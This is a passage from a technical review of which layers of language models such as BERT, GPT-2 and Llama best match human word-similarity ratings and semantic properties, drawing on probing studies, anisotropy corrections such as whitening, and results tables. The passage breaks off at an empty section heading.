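Cosine similarity has no weights to learn, so if valence accounts for 1% of the variation in a layer's vectors, it will hardly affect any cosine. A probe can still find the right direction and ignore the other 99%. So a high $R^2$ gives little evidence about how the layer arranges words overall, or whether the model uses the property at all.

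### GPT-2 before and after the word

In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) tested the same vectors both ways. They compared a 24-layer GPT-2 with a two-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. For each word, they averaged vectors over up to 500 sentences, once at the word itself and once at the position just before it, where the model predicts the word.

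For the probes, Derby and colleagues used 638 concepts for which people had listed properties, such as *is green* or *is a fruit*. A separate linear classifier for each property predicted which concepts have it. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if it finds most of the concepts with the property and wrongly picks few others. They also used brain recordings of people viewing 60 words to test whether words with similar vectors produce similar brain responses. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Each cell below gives the best layer, followed by its score.

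| Test | GPT-2, before the word | GPT-2, after the word | LSTM, after the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | 23 (0.251) | 2 (0.544) | 1 (0.444) |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | 23 (0.439) | 8 (0.749) | 1 (0.709) |
| SimLex-999 | 3 (0.124) | 3 (0.561) | 2 (0.423) |
| MEN | 23 (0.409) | 6 (0.730) | 1 (0.644) |
| Brain responses (fMRI) | 23 (0.627) | 14 (0.673) | 1 (0.681) |
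| Brain responses (MEG) | 23 (0.648) | 16 (0.696) | 1 (0.701) |
| Listed properties (F1) | 23 (38.35) | 21 (45.72) | 2 (41.14) |

Once GPT-2 has processed the word, its cosines match human similarity ratings best in the lowest third of the model, but the probes work best at layer 21. The upper layers still contain information about the properties of a concept such as an apple, even though their cosines rank word pairs less well. The switch from cosines to probes may not explain the whole difference, because the human data also changed, from similarity ratings to lists of properties. Comparing the cosines with the number of properties that two concepts share would separate the effects of these two changes.

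Bommasani and colleagues used up to about 50 sentences per word for GPT-2. Derby and colleagues used up to 500 with a larger version of the model, and the lower layers still did better on the similarity tests.

At the position just before the word, layer 23 was best on every test except SimLex-999, where all the scores were very low. GPT-2 had not yet seen the word, but the property probes still reached 84% of the score they reached once it had, so the text leading up to *apple* evidently reveals a lot about apples. The text after *apple* may be just as informative, so part of the high score at layer 21 could come from the model's predictions of the next word, averaged over hundreds of sentences. Derby and colleagues suggest that the model builds up knowledge about a concept to prepare for what comes next.

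### 58 properties in ten models

In *Where meaning lives*, the largest study of this kind, Tikhomirova and Wulff tested five 24-layer encoders, including BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The decoders were Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-24B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers.

The dataset contains 9,966 words with data on 58 features from dozens of earlier studies. Only 21 of these features are ratings of a word's meaning, such as its valence, its concreteness or how strongly it evokes taste. Another 16 are counts from collections of text, mostly of how often a word occurs or how many documents contain it. Fourteen record how quickly or accurately people recognise, pronounce or classify a word, and most of the rest concern how familiar it is or when people learn it. An average over all 58 features therefore only partly reflects meaning.

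Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its vectors over 50 sentences from web pages. For every feature, layer and method, they drew 4,000 words at random and split them into five equal parts. They predicted the ratings in each part with a ridge regression trained on the other four. They did all this ten times and averaged the results.

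They then shuffled the human values among the words and repeated the procedure. A probe can't learn anything true from shuffled values, so its score serves as a control. Their main measure, selectivity, is the difference between the two scores:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

Both methods that used context beat the isolated word. Median selectivity rose by 0.112, and every feature improved. Averaging over 50 sentences did best, but the single question came close. In a decoder, the question's gain can't come from information about the particular word, because the text before it is identical for all 9,966 words. The isolated word probably does worse because models train on running text, which makes a word with nothing before it an unusual input.

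Selectivity also peaked earlier and differed less between layers when words appeared in context than when they were isolated. With context, it stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak across large parts of the models, so many layers are nearly as good as the best one. But the models varied a good deal. RoBERTa-large had a very broad plateau, while Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle and fell off steeply on both sides.

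By selectivity, the final layer was never the best for any feature in any model. The results for the last fifth of the layers are more informative:

| Last fifth of the layers | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers, by selectivity | 7.41% | 0.86% |
| Share of best layers, by raw $R^2$ | 29.66% | 0.52% |
| Average drop in selectivity | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Average drop in raw $R^2$ | 0.027 | 0.051 |

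If the best layers were spread evenly, 20% of them would be in the last fifth of the network. The percentages fit a total of 580 cases per architecture (58 features × five models × the two methods that use context). For decoders, the best layer would then be in the last fifth in five cases by selectivity and three by raw fit. For encoders, it would be there in 43 cases by selectivity, which is less than an even share, and 172 by raw fit, which is more.

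### Why selectivity and raw fit disagree

The scores on shuffled values ranged from -0.58 to -0.01, so no probe appeared to predict meaningless values. Selectivity subtracts these negative scores from the raw fit, which raises it by between 0.01 and 0.58. A layer can therefore rank highest on selectivity because its score on shuffled values is more negative.

With shuffled values, the best strategy is to predict the average for every word. Anything else that the probe picks up from its training words is noise, which makes its predictions worse. If the vectors of $n$ training words, stacked into a matrix, have singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the expected score is roughly

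$$R^2_{\text{rand}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left(\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \alpha}\right)^2$$

Each term is close to 1 for a direction in which the vectors vary a lot and close to 0 for one in which they barely vary, so the sum counts the directions the probe can use. (The formula understates the loss when this sum is large compared with $n$.) A layer whose vectors vary widely in many directions gets a lower control score, and so a larger bonus, whether or not it contains information about the feature.

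Layers can rank differently by raw $R^2$ than by selectivity, which is raw $R^2$ minus the control score. In an invented example, a middle layer has a raw $R^2$ of 0.60 and a control score of -0.30, while an upper layer has 0.62 and -0.20. The upper layer predicts the ratings better, but its selectivity is 0.82, lower than the middle layer's 0.90.

Something like this must have happened in the encoders. In the last fifth of their layers, selectivity was on average 0.054 below its peak, while raw fit was only 0.027 below its peak. The control scores there must therefore have been at least 0.027 closer to zero than in the layers with the highest selectivity. So at least half of the drop in selectivity came from the control scores rather than from a poorer fit to the human data.

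Selectivity overcorrects for the noise that a probe picks up when trained on the real ratings. If a layer can predict 60% of the variation in a rating, only the other 40% behaves like shuffled values, so the real probe loses roughly 40% of what the control loses, but selectivity adds back the full amount.

Raw fit on new words is the better measure of which layer a rating is easiest to predict from. By this measure, the upper layers of encoders do well, and using them reduces fit only slightly on average. The last layers of decoders do poorly whichever measure is used.

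### Word frequency early, feelings later

To compare the depth of different features, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass, which takes the whole curve into account instead of just its peak:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s selectivity minus the lowest selectivity of any layer. In a made-up model with four layers and selectivities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, $\Delta_\ell$ is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The centre of mass is at a relative depth of 0.69, deeper than the peak at 0.5.

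Word frequency had an early centre of mass, and valence, concreteness and social meaning had later ones. When Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the features by depth in each model, the rankings of any two models correlated at more than 0.30, and some pairs with the same architecture exceeded 0.70. If the 58 features were independent, the standard error would be about 0.13, so even the weakest agreement is probably not due to chance. That agreement is fairly loose, though, and the features are far from independent, since ten of them are frequency counts from different sources and would be expected to have similar depths.

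The shared order held when Tikhomirova and Wulff removed the frequency counts and the measures of how varied a word's contexts are. However, the analysis still included familiarity, age of learning and speed of recognition, which all correlate with frequency. The best-supported part of the order is therefore a broad contrast between how well known a word is and what it means. It makes sense that frequency comes early, because the input embedding can store how common a token is without using information from any other token.

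Properties of meaning show less sign of an order across the layers. In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020) predicted people's ratings of 535 words, on a scale from 0 to 6, for 65 properties ranging from shape and sound to emotion. They averaged each word's vectors over 250 sentences and used a small neural network as the probe, which could also pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. In BERT-base, most properties peaked in the later layers and a smaller group peaked in the middle. These groups matched domains such as vision and hearing about as well as chance, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

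Choosing a separate layer for each property also helped little. BERT-base's best single layer had an average $R^2$ of 0.667, and using each property's best layer raised this to 0.678. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest of 13 noisy scores. Replacing the random sentences with ten that used each word in the intended sense helped far more, raising BERT-large's average from 0.679 to 0.729. GPT-2 again did worst, with an average of 0.615 for the small version.

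### Concreteness and valence up close

Ghosh and Jiang found concreteness in much earlier layers than the general order would suggest. They tested four decoders with 8 to 20 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt asked for a noun's concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5, with or without a sentence from Wikipedia. A small neural network predicted the noun's human rating from the vector of the prompt's last token. The correlation between predicted and human ratings was already high in the earliest layers of every model.

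When the nouns were given without a sentence, the correlation reached 0.98 in all four models. This is suspiciously high, since Kello and colleagues put the best correlations between word vectors and ratings of this kind at about 0.9. The Wikipedia data could include up to 20 sentences with the same noun, so the network could have memorised the ratings unless Ghosh and Jiang put all of a noun's sentences in either the training data or the test data. It could have done so using any layer that identifies the noun, including the earliest ones.

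When the prompt included a sentence, the correlation peaked early and then declined. The decline may mean that later layers better represent the noun's meaning in the sentence. The human rating is for the word alone, so the rating for *chain* doesn't account for abstract uses such as "the chain of events". Ghosh and Jiang also applied their probe to 500 pairs of sentences with a literal and a figurative use of the same noun, such as a damaged roof and a roof on salaries. In Llama 3.1, the predicted concreteness was lower for the figurative use from layer 2 onwards.

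BERT's word vectors are similarly stable in part and changed in part by context. In *Meaning Modulations and Stability in Large Language Models*, Günther, Bianchi and colleagues compared them with similarity and relatedness ratings, with how quickly people recognise words, and with priming, where one word speeds up the response to a related one. They concluded that each word's meaning has a stable core but also shifts systematically with context, even within a single dictionary sense. Ratings of isolated words presumably reflect this core, which averaging a word's vectors across sentences brings out. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* found that averaged BERT vectors generally predict perceptual ratings better than word2vec vectors do.

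The best layer for valence isn't fixed either. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) measured how far 44,728 words lie along a single valence direction in a model. Their positions matched human ratings best at layer 6, with a correlation of 0.71. For arousal, meaning how exciting or calming a word is, the best correlation was only 0.23, at layer 7. The paper attributes this to arousal depending on the situation, which a single word can't supply. Disagreement among human raters may also contribute. When Kello and colleagues had chatbots rate words, arousal was among the three properties with the weakest agreement with human ratings, and agreement tended to be weaker where the human raters differed more.

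*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two decoders by building a vector for each emotion from stories, finding the main direction in which these vectors differ, and comparing it with human valence ratings. In Apertus 8B, the correlation was close to zero in the first half of the model, then rose sharply and passed 0.60 at layer 21, about 63% of the way up. Gemma-4-E4B reached a similar peak but had the opposite profile across layers. The method may exaggerate this contrast because it detects valence only in layers where valence is the main difference between the emotions. A trained probe could also detect valence in layers where it is a minor difference.

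## How the measurement moves the best layer

The studies described so far differ in their models, words and human tasks, so it is hard to tell why their best layers differ. Some researchers have kept the model and the words fixed and changed only how they obtained or compared the vectors. Either change can move the best layer from the lower half of a model to the upper half.

### One noun in four inputs

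In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. They compared each layer with the model's own word choices, not human ones. The study shows how far the extraction method can move the best-matching layer, but not which layer best matches human judgments.

The models completed more than 17.5 million trials. In each forced-choice trial, a model saw a noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Across 313 trials per noun, every other noun appeared once as an option. The prompt gives *cat* and *leash* as the example answer for *dog*, so the task mixes similarity with relatedness. In each free-association trial, the model wrote five words it associated with a noun, with 126 trials per noun.

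For each task, the researchers built a table with one row per noun and one column per response. They gave more weight to responses that the model chose for a noun more often than expected by chance. Two nouns count as similar if their rows have a high cosine. *Cup* and *mug*, for example, would be similar if the model tended to choose the same words for both.

They then compared the table with each layer by representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of nouns $i$ and $j$, let $S^{\text{hid}}_\ell(i,j)$ be the cosine between their vectors at layer $\ell$, and $S^{\text{beh}}(i,j)$ the cosine between their rows in the table. The layer's score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of cosines:

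$$r_\ell = \text{corr}\left(\{S^{\text{hid}}_\ell(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{\text{beh}}(i,j)\}_{i<j}\right)$$

The condition $i<j$ means each pair counts once. The researchers sampled 500,000 pairs. RSA compares only similarities, so the thousands of numbers in a hidden state don't need counterparts in a table of word choices.

| Input from which the noun's vector came | Mean correlation with forced choices | Mean correlation with free associations | Depth of the forced-choice peak |
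|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences from web pages, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | about 72% |
| "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 30% |

The 30% figure is an average over the three prompts. A second measure, which counts how many of a noun's nearest neighbours are the same in the layer and the table, gave a similar shift. The peak was at about layer 23 for averaged vectors and typically between layers 8 and 12 for the prompts.

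The models varied a good deal around these averages. Gemma 2 had a mean correlation of 0.55 when the vectors came from the forced-choice instructions, while Qwen 2.5 had only 0.08 with averaged vectors.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which weakens a signal that a prompt about the word brings out. This fits the results in the early and middle layers, where the correlation with forced choices was 0.31 for averaged vectors and 0.47 for the prompts. It doesn't fully explain why, with averaged vectors, the later layers do better than the early ones. Noise from using only 50 sentences can't explain that either, because it hurts the upper layers most.

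The model's next-word predictions may also contribute. In a fixed prompt, the text after the noun is the same for all 5,000 nouns, so upper layers that prepare the prediction may contain little information about the noun. In natural sentences, the words after *cup* depend partly on what cups are. A prompt that focuses on the noun but leaves the next words open would test this.

Averaging can be the better method. It gave the best predictions of rated properties in *Where meaning lives*, where a trained probe could filter out the directions in which topics vary.

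Over all layers, models and inputs, the mean correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Much of this difference is probably because even similar nouns often have few responses in common in the free-association table. Models could answer with any word in that task, and most produced more than 15,000 different ones, whereas forced choice used the same 5,000 possible responses for every noun.

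### Crowded vectors

How we compare vectors also matters, chiefly because of anisotropy. Suppose a layer gives three words the vectors $(10,1,0)$, $(10,0,1)$ and $(10,-1,-1)$. All three pairs have cosines above 0.97, because their shared first component, 10, outweighs the other two. The mean of the three vectors is $(10,0,0)$. Subtracting this mean (mean-centring) leaves $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,-1,-1)$. The first two vectors now have a cosine of 0, and the third has a cosine of -0.71 with each of them.

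Centring leaves the order of these three pairs unchanged, so a Spearman correlation would not change either. High cosines are thus no problem in themselves. The order can change, though, when some words lie much closer to the mean than others. Write two vectors as $c+u$ and $c+v$, where $c$ is the shared mean and $u$ and $v$ are short and at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos(c+u,\ c+v) \approx 1 - \frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\|c\|^2}$$

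Raw cosine therefore ranks pairs by the distance between $u$ and $v$, while centred cosine ranks them by the angle. For example, $(10,\,0.1,\,0)$ and $(10,\,0,\,0.1)$ have a raw cosine of 0.9999, higher than the 0.996 of $(10,2,0)$ and $(10,3,0)$. If the mean is again $(10,0,0)$, centring changes the cosine to 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The first pair had a high raw cosine only because both vectors were close to the mean.

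Schiekiera and colleagues centred all their vectors, so a shared mean can't have caused the shift from 30% to 72%. They also used a regression to predict each layer's cosines from several sources, including the model's own choices and the layers of the other seven models. When they left the vectors uncentred, the average $R^2$ fell from 0.587 to 0.503, but the best layers stayed at a similar depth. At least in these decoders, centring seems to affect the scores more than the depth of the best layer.

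### A few dominant dimensions

Centring can't correct a dimension (a position in the vector) whose values are huge and vary widely from word to word. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such dimensions in 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, and they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11, one of XLNet's 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of the average cosine, and one of BERT's contributed 88%. No dimension of word2vec contributed more than about 3%.

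A dimension with the same large value for every token would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are closest. To test whether the large dimensions in these models do change which pairs are closest, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one and correlated the new cosines with the old. At the input embeddings of BERT and XLNet, the new cosines accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the old ones. They accounted for only 5% in layer 11 of BERT and 3% in the last layer of XLNet, so raw cosine in those layers depends largely on one dimension.

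That number probably has little to do with word meaning. The dominant dimensions often respond to full stops or to the first position in the text. Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but the effect was larger in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested several corrections against human ratings from RG65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, using word vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising, which Liu and colleagues later used on Llama 2, worked best. It improved agreement with human ratings in almost every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers.

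Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. If a dimension's values range from -50 to 50 with a mean of 0, subtracting the mean leaves it as dominant as before.

These results also affect the earlier finding that a word's vectors vary most in the upper layers. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five most dominant dimensions, self-similarity was high in every layer. A few dimensions therefore produced some of the apparent effect of context, and they may have reflected little more than the word's position in the text.

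However, the figures for random tokens probably overstate the harm to word comparisons. In layer 4 of BERT, one dimension already accounted for more than half of the variation in cosines, yet layer 4 of the English BERT that Vulić and colleagues tested was practically tied with the best layer on Multi-SimLex. Random tokens include full stops and words at the start of a text, whereas averaging a word's vectors over many sentences evens out most differences in position.

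### The last layer after correction

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested the same four models on a wider range of tasks and found that post-processing helped the upper layers most. They averaged each word's vectors over 50 to 200 sentences. Besides standardising, they tried all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then removes the seven or so directions in which the vectors vary most. The table shows XLNet's average score over tests of similarity, relatedness and analogy.

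| XLNet layer | Raw | Standardised | All-but-the-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| 8 | 0.561 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| 11 | 0.578 | 0.634 | 0.604 |
| 12 | 0.458 | 0.651 | 0.556 |

The best layer of XLNet depends on which of two reasonable corrections is used. With raw vectors, the last layer is the worst of all 13. Standardising raises its score by 0.193 and makes it the best, while the score of layer 4 hardly changes. With all-but-the-top, layer 4 is the best again. The best scores under the two corrections, 0.651 and 0.652, are practically equal.

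Standardising did not improve the last layer of every model, and it lowered the scores of RoBERTa's last two layers. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the values in those layers vary so little that dividing by their standard deviation amplifies noise. Timkey and van Schijndel had reported an improvement in the same layers. The two teams calculated the means and standard deviations from different samples, which may explain the conflict, but neither team tested this.

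A more thorough correction is whitening, which Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, used to improve a test for social bias in word vectors. If $\mu$ is the mean vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of a large sample, whitening replaces each vector $x$ with

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Standardising gives every dimension the same variance. Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions, so the sample varies equally in all directions. Ono and colleagues applied whitening to word2vec and to the last layers of three 12-layer models, with up to 20 sentences per word.

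| Vectors | SimLex-999, raw | SimLex-999, whitened | WordSim-353, raw | WordSim-353, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer | 0.412 | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.266 | 0.457 | 0.446 | 0.559 |
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.097 | 0.411 | 0.263 | 0.620 |
| word2vec | 0.441 | 0.469 | 0.686 | 0.661 |

GPT-2 gained most from whitening. Before whitening, the average cosine between random vectors in its last layer was 0.997, and the layer's agreement with SimLex-999 was close to zero. Whitening barely changed word2vec, whose vectors were already well spread out.

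Ono and colleagues did not test lower layers, but the results of Bommasani and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much of the last layer's deficit remains after whitening. With about 50 sentences per word and raw cosine, Bommasani and colleagues' best layers scored higher on SimLex-999 than the raw last layers in the table, by 0.089 for BERT-base and 0.244 for RoBERTa-base. Whitening the last layers reduces these gaps to 0.036 and 0.053, so more than half of the deficit on SimLex-999 seems to come from raw cosine.

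The remaining gaps are only slightly larger than the standard error of about 0.03. Using more sentences could shrink them further, because it helps upper layers most, but they could grow if whitening also improves the lower layers. GPT-2 probably has a larger gap left, since Derby and colleagues reached 0.561 with layer 3 of a bigger version, far above the 0.411 reached with whitening.

### When a correction removes meaning

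A correction can also worsen the match with human judgments, because some of the directions it shrinks may carry meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales such as *soft*–*hard* and *kind*–*cruel*. For each scale, they found a direction in the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Whitening the embeddings lowered the average correlation by about 20%.

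Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the scales overlap in people's minds. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind, and the model's directions for softness and kindness also overlap. Whitening separates such directions, which removes a pattern the model shares with the raters.

This test covers only layer 0 and compares words with scales rather than with each other. Still, together with the lower scores of BERT's early layers after standardising, it suggests that a correction may hurt the lowest layers while helping the highest. A corrected curve is therefore not necessarily the true one. A peak that appears under raw cosine, standardising and whitening would be much better evidence than a peak under only one of them.

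### Larger decoders

In newer and larger decoders, the distortion can affect layers other than the last. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that abnormally large values in the hidden states appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and diminish in the final ones. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that cosines between words jumped at the second layer and then fell in the Llama models it examined. Raw cosine might therefore understate how well the early and middle layers of such models match human judgments, and correcting for the distortion could make the best layer an earlier one instead of a later one.

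The size of the problem differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded values of around 8,000 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and an OLMo model with 7 billion. In middle layers with very large values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared directions that represent negation in different languages and found that a single dimension strongly inflated the cosines between them in two Gemma 3 models. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest dimension changed the average cosine by at most 0.002. The effect of correcting for such dimensions may therefore depend heavily on the model family.

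The largest values mostly occur at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, so they have little effect on a noun in the middle of a sentence. Including the first token can make the results useless. When *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged over all the tokens of an input to a decoder, almost any two words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1.000.

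A word fed in alone may itself be the first token if the software adds no marker before it. This could be one reason the pretrained Qwen models, which received bare words, did much worse on the three-terms task than their instruction-tuned versions, which received a chat template. Linhardt and colleagues centred the vectors, but centring does not remove a dimension whose values differ widely between single-token and multi-token words.

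Changing how vectors are compared can improve the match with human judgments even when the vectors come from a carefully built prompt. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, cosine similarity between vectors from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a correlation of 0.705 with SimLex-999. Correlating the ranks of the numbers in the two vectors instead, which limits the influence of very large values, raised it to 0.771.

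None of these studies of larger decoders scores every layer against human similarity ratings both before and after a correction. The closest is Liu and colleagues' test on words in context, where standardising moved Llama 2's best layer up with one input and slightly down with another.

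## Why the best layer is often below the output

Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences removes most of the noise that context adds, and whitening removes anisotropy, but neither fully closes the gap between BERT's last layer and its best one. What the layers compute must also matter. The match with human judgments improves from the input embedding to the best layer, which seems to be partly because the model joins the pieces of split words and uses context to settle a word's sense. The match then worsens toward the output, and the best-supported cause is that upper layers prepare a prediction.

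### Joining the pieces of a word

A model that splits *unhappiness* into *un*, *h* and *appiness* starts with three input embeddings, none of which represents the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 combines such pieces into words.

One experiment took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them into pieces, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. It then compared the last piece's vector at each layer with the rows of the input embedding table to find the closest one. The share of words whose closest row was the one for the whole word began to rise after layer 4, peaked at over 80% around layer 15, and then declined. The decline may mark a switch to predicting the next token.

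Some words are not in the model's vocabulary, so it always splits them into pieces. For these, the researchers inserted the last piece's hidden state into a prompt that told the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word 64% of the time. Vectors from later layers worked less well, and for 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

Attention seems to act first. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a split word attends heavily to the pieces before it, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. Feed-forward networks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted these additions, which occurred in only about 5% of the layers, the share of recovered words fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random additions had almost no effect.

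The joined vector also affects what the model can do with the word. When the researchers artificially split country names into pieces, Llama 2 named the right capital 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when they deleted random feed-forward additions, and to 41% when they deleted the ones that matched the country's name.

If joining word pieces were the main reason for the rise, agreement with human ratings should climb through roughly the first half of the model for split words and hardly at all for words kept as single tokens. Most models keep frequent words whole, and rating sets such as SimLex-999 mostly contain frequent words like *cup* and *student*. The BERT studies also averaged the vectors of a word's tokens, so even the layer 0 vector included every piece. The tiny gain over the input embedding in English BERT is therefore about what one would expect.

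### Choosing a sense

The input embedding of *bank* also can't favour the river over the money. Later layers can, but only if the input contains something to choose by. When a decoder reads a one-token word with nothing before it, attention has nothing else to draw on, so every later vector is a fixed function of the input embedding:

$$h_\ell(w) = F_\ell(e_w)$$

where $e_w$ is the input embedding of word $w$ and $F_\ell$ stands for all the processing up to layer $\ell$. The layers can still move words closer together or further apart, and the feed-forward networks can add associations they learned in training. But they can't find out which sense the rater had in mind. This is why we should expect little gain for common words seen alone. The gain should be larger when researchers supply sentences and keep the senses apart, as it was when Chronis and Erk gave each word several vectors.

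### Preparing a prediction

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer network on three tasks to find out how a model's training affects what its layers retain. One version predicted the next token, like a decoder, another predicted hidden words, like BERT, and the third encoded sentences for translation. All three had the same training text and starting weights, so any difference between them had to come from the task.

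The researchers measured how much each layer's vectors reveal about the token at that position. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between token and cluster:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(t,c)$ is the probability that an occurrence is token $t$ and falls in cluster $c$. The measure is 0 if knowing the cluster does not help to guess the token, and highest if every cluster contains only one token.

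In the next-token model, information about the current token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. It fell much less in the translation model, whose vectors aren't used directly to make predictions, so depth alone doesn't make a network lose information about the current token.

The difference comes from what each model is trained to predict. At the word *cup* in "a cup of tea", a decoder's top layer has to predict the next word, *of*, and needs to retain *cup* only as far as that helps. An encoder trained on masked words has to predict *cup* itself at that position. It can't simply copy its input, because most of the 15% of tokens it has to predict in training have been hidden or replaced. It first gathers information from the surrounding words and then works out which word belongs there. We should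 therefore expect a decoder to lose the current word sooner than an encoder.

A second test by Voita and colleagues gave much the same result. They mixed 1,000 vectors of one word with 9,000 vectors of words that had similar input embeddings, and counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the upper layers of the next-token model, the vectors for *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* overlapped, while the masked model separated them again. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found a similar pattern in RoBERTa by turning each layer's vectors into guesses at a word. The guesses were mostly real words in the lowest layers but rare character strings and punctuation by layers 6 to 8, and the curve across all layers was U-shaped.

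#### Does it match the human data?

The comparison of ten models in *Where meaning lives* fits the expected difference between encoders and decoders well. By raw fit, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers far more often in encoders than in decoders. However, every decoder had over 20 times as many parameters as any encoder, so the training task was not the only difference between the groups. Voita and colleagues removed such differences but didn't compare their models with human ratings, and nobody has yet done both.

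Llama 2 also fits this explanation. Its accuracy on words in context peaked in an early layer when measured at the word itself, but kept rising in later layers when measured at the token before it. Liu and colleagues cite the work on six-layer models as a reason to expect this pattern.

The recovery in the top layers of masked models is less evident in the human data. Above layer 9, English BERT regains only a fifth of its earlier drop on Multi-SimLex, and Finnish BERT shows no recovery.

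A likely reason is that a layer can identify a word without placing it near similar words. For example, a layer could give every word its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Its vectors would identify every word perfectly, but *cup* would be as far from *mug* as from *cloud*, so the layer would be useless for predicting similarity ratings. Similarly, the top layers of BERT could contain enough information to identify a word even if they don't place it near words with similar meanings.

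In decoders the same distinction has the opposite effect. A vector could fail to distinguish *cup* from *mug* and still match human ratings fairly well, because both words often come before *of*. Antonyms should cause more trouble. *Hot* and *cold* both come before *water*, so a layer that mostly encodes next-word predictions would place them close together and score lower on SimLex-999. Derby and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggest that vectors made of predictions have this weakness. Vectors taken just before a word, where the model could only predict it, did far worse on SimLex-999 than on MEN, which tests relatedness.

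Decoder layers near the output can still match human judgments well when the next words reflect the word's meaning, as they do after "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", or in the natural sentences of *From Associations to Activations*. The prediction account therefore implies a weaker match near the output only when the next words are only weakly related to the meaning that people are judging.

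#### Larger decoders don't forget steadily

Larger decoders don't show the steady loss seen in the six-layer model. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then dropped again near the output.

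Combining word pieces into whole words could explain a little of the dip in probe accuracy. Once the vector for *ts* represents *cats*, a probe that has to identify the token *ts* will do worse. But most tokens in ordinary English text are whole words, so this can't be the main cause. If the match with human ratings depended only on how much information about the current word a layer keeps, these decoders should match worst in their middle layers, and in most studies they don't.

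#### BERT's other training task

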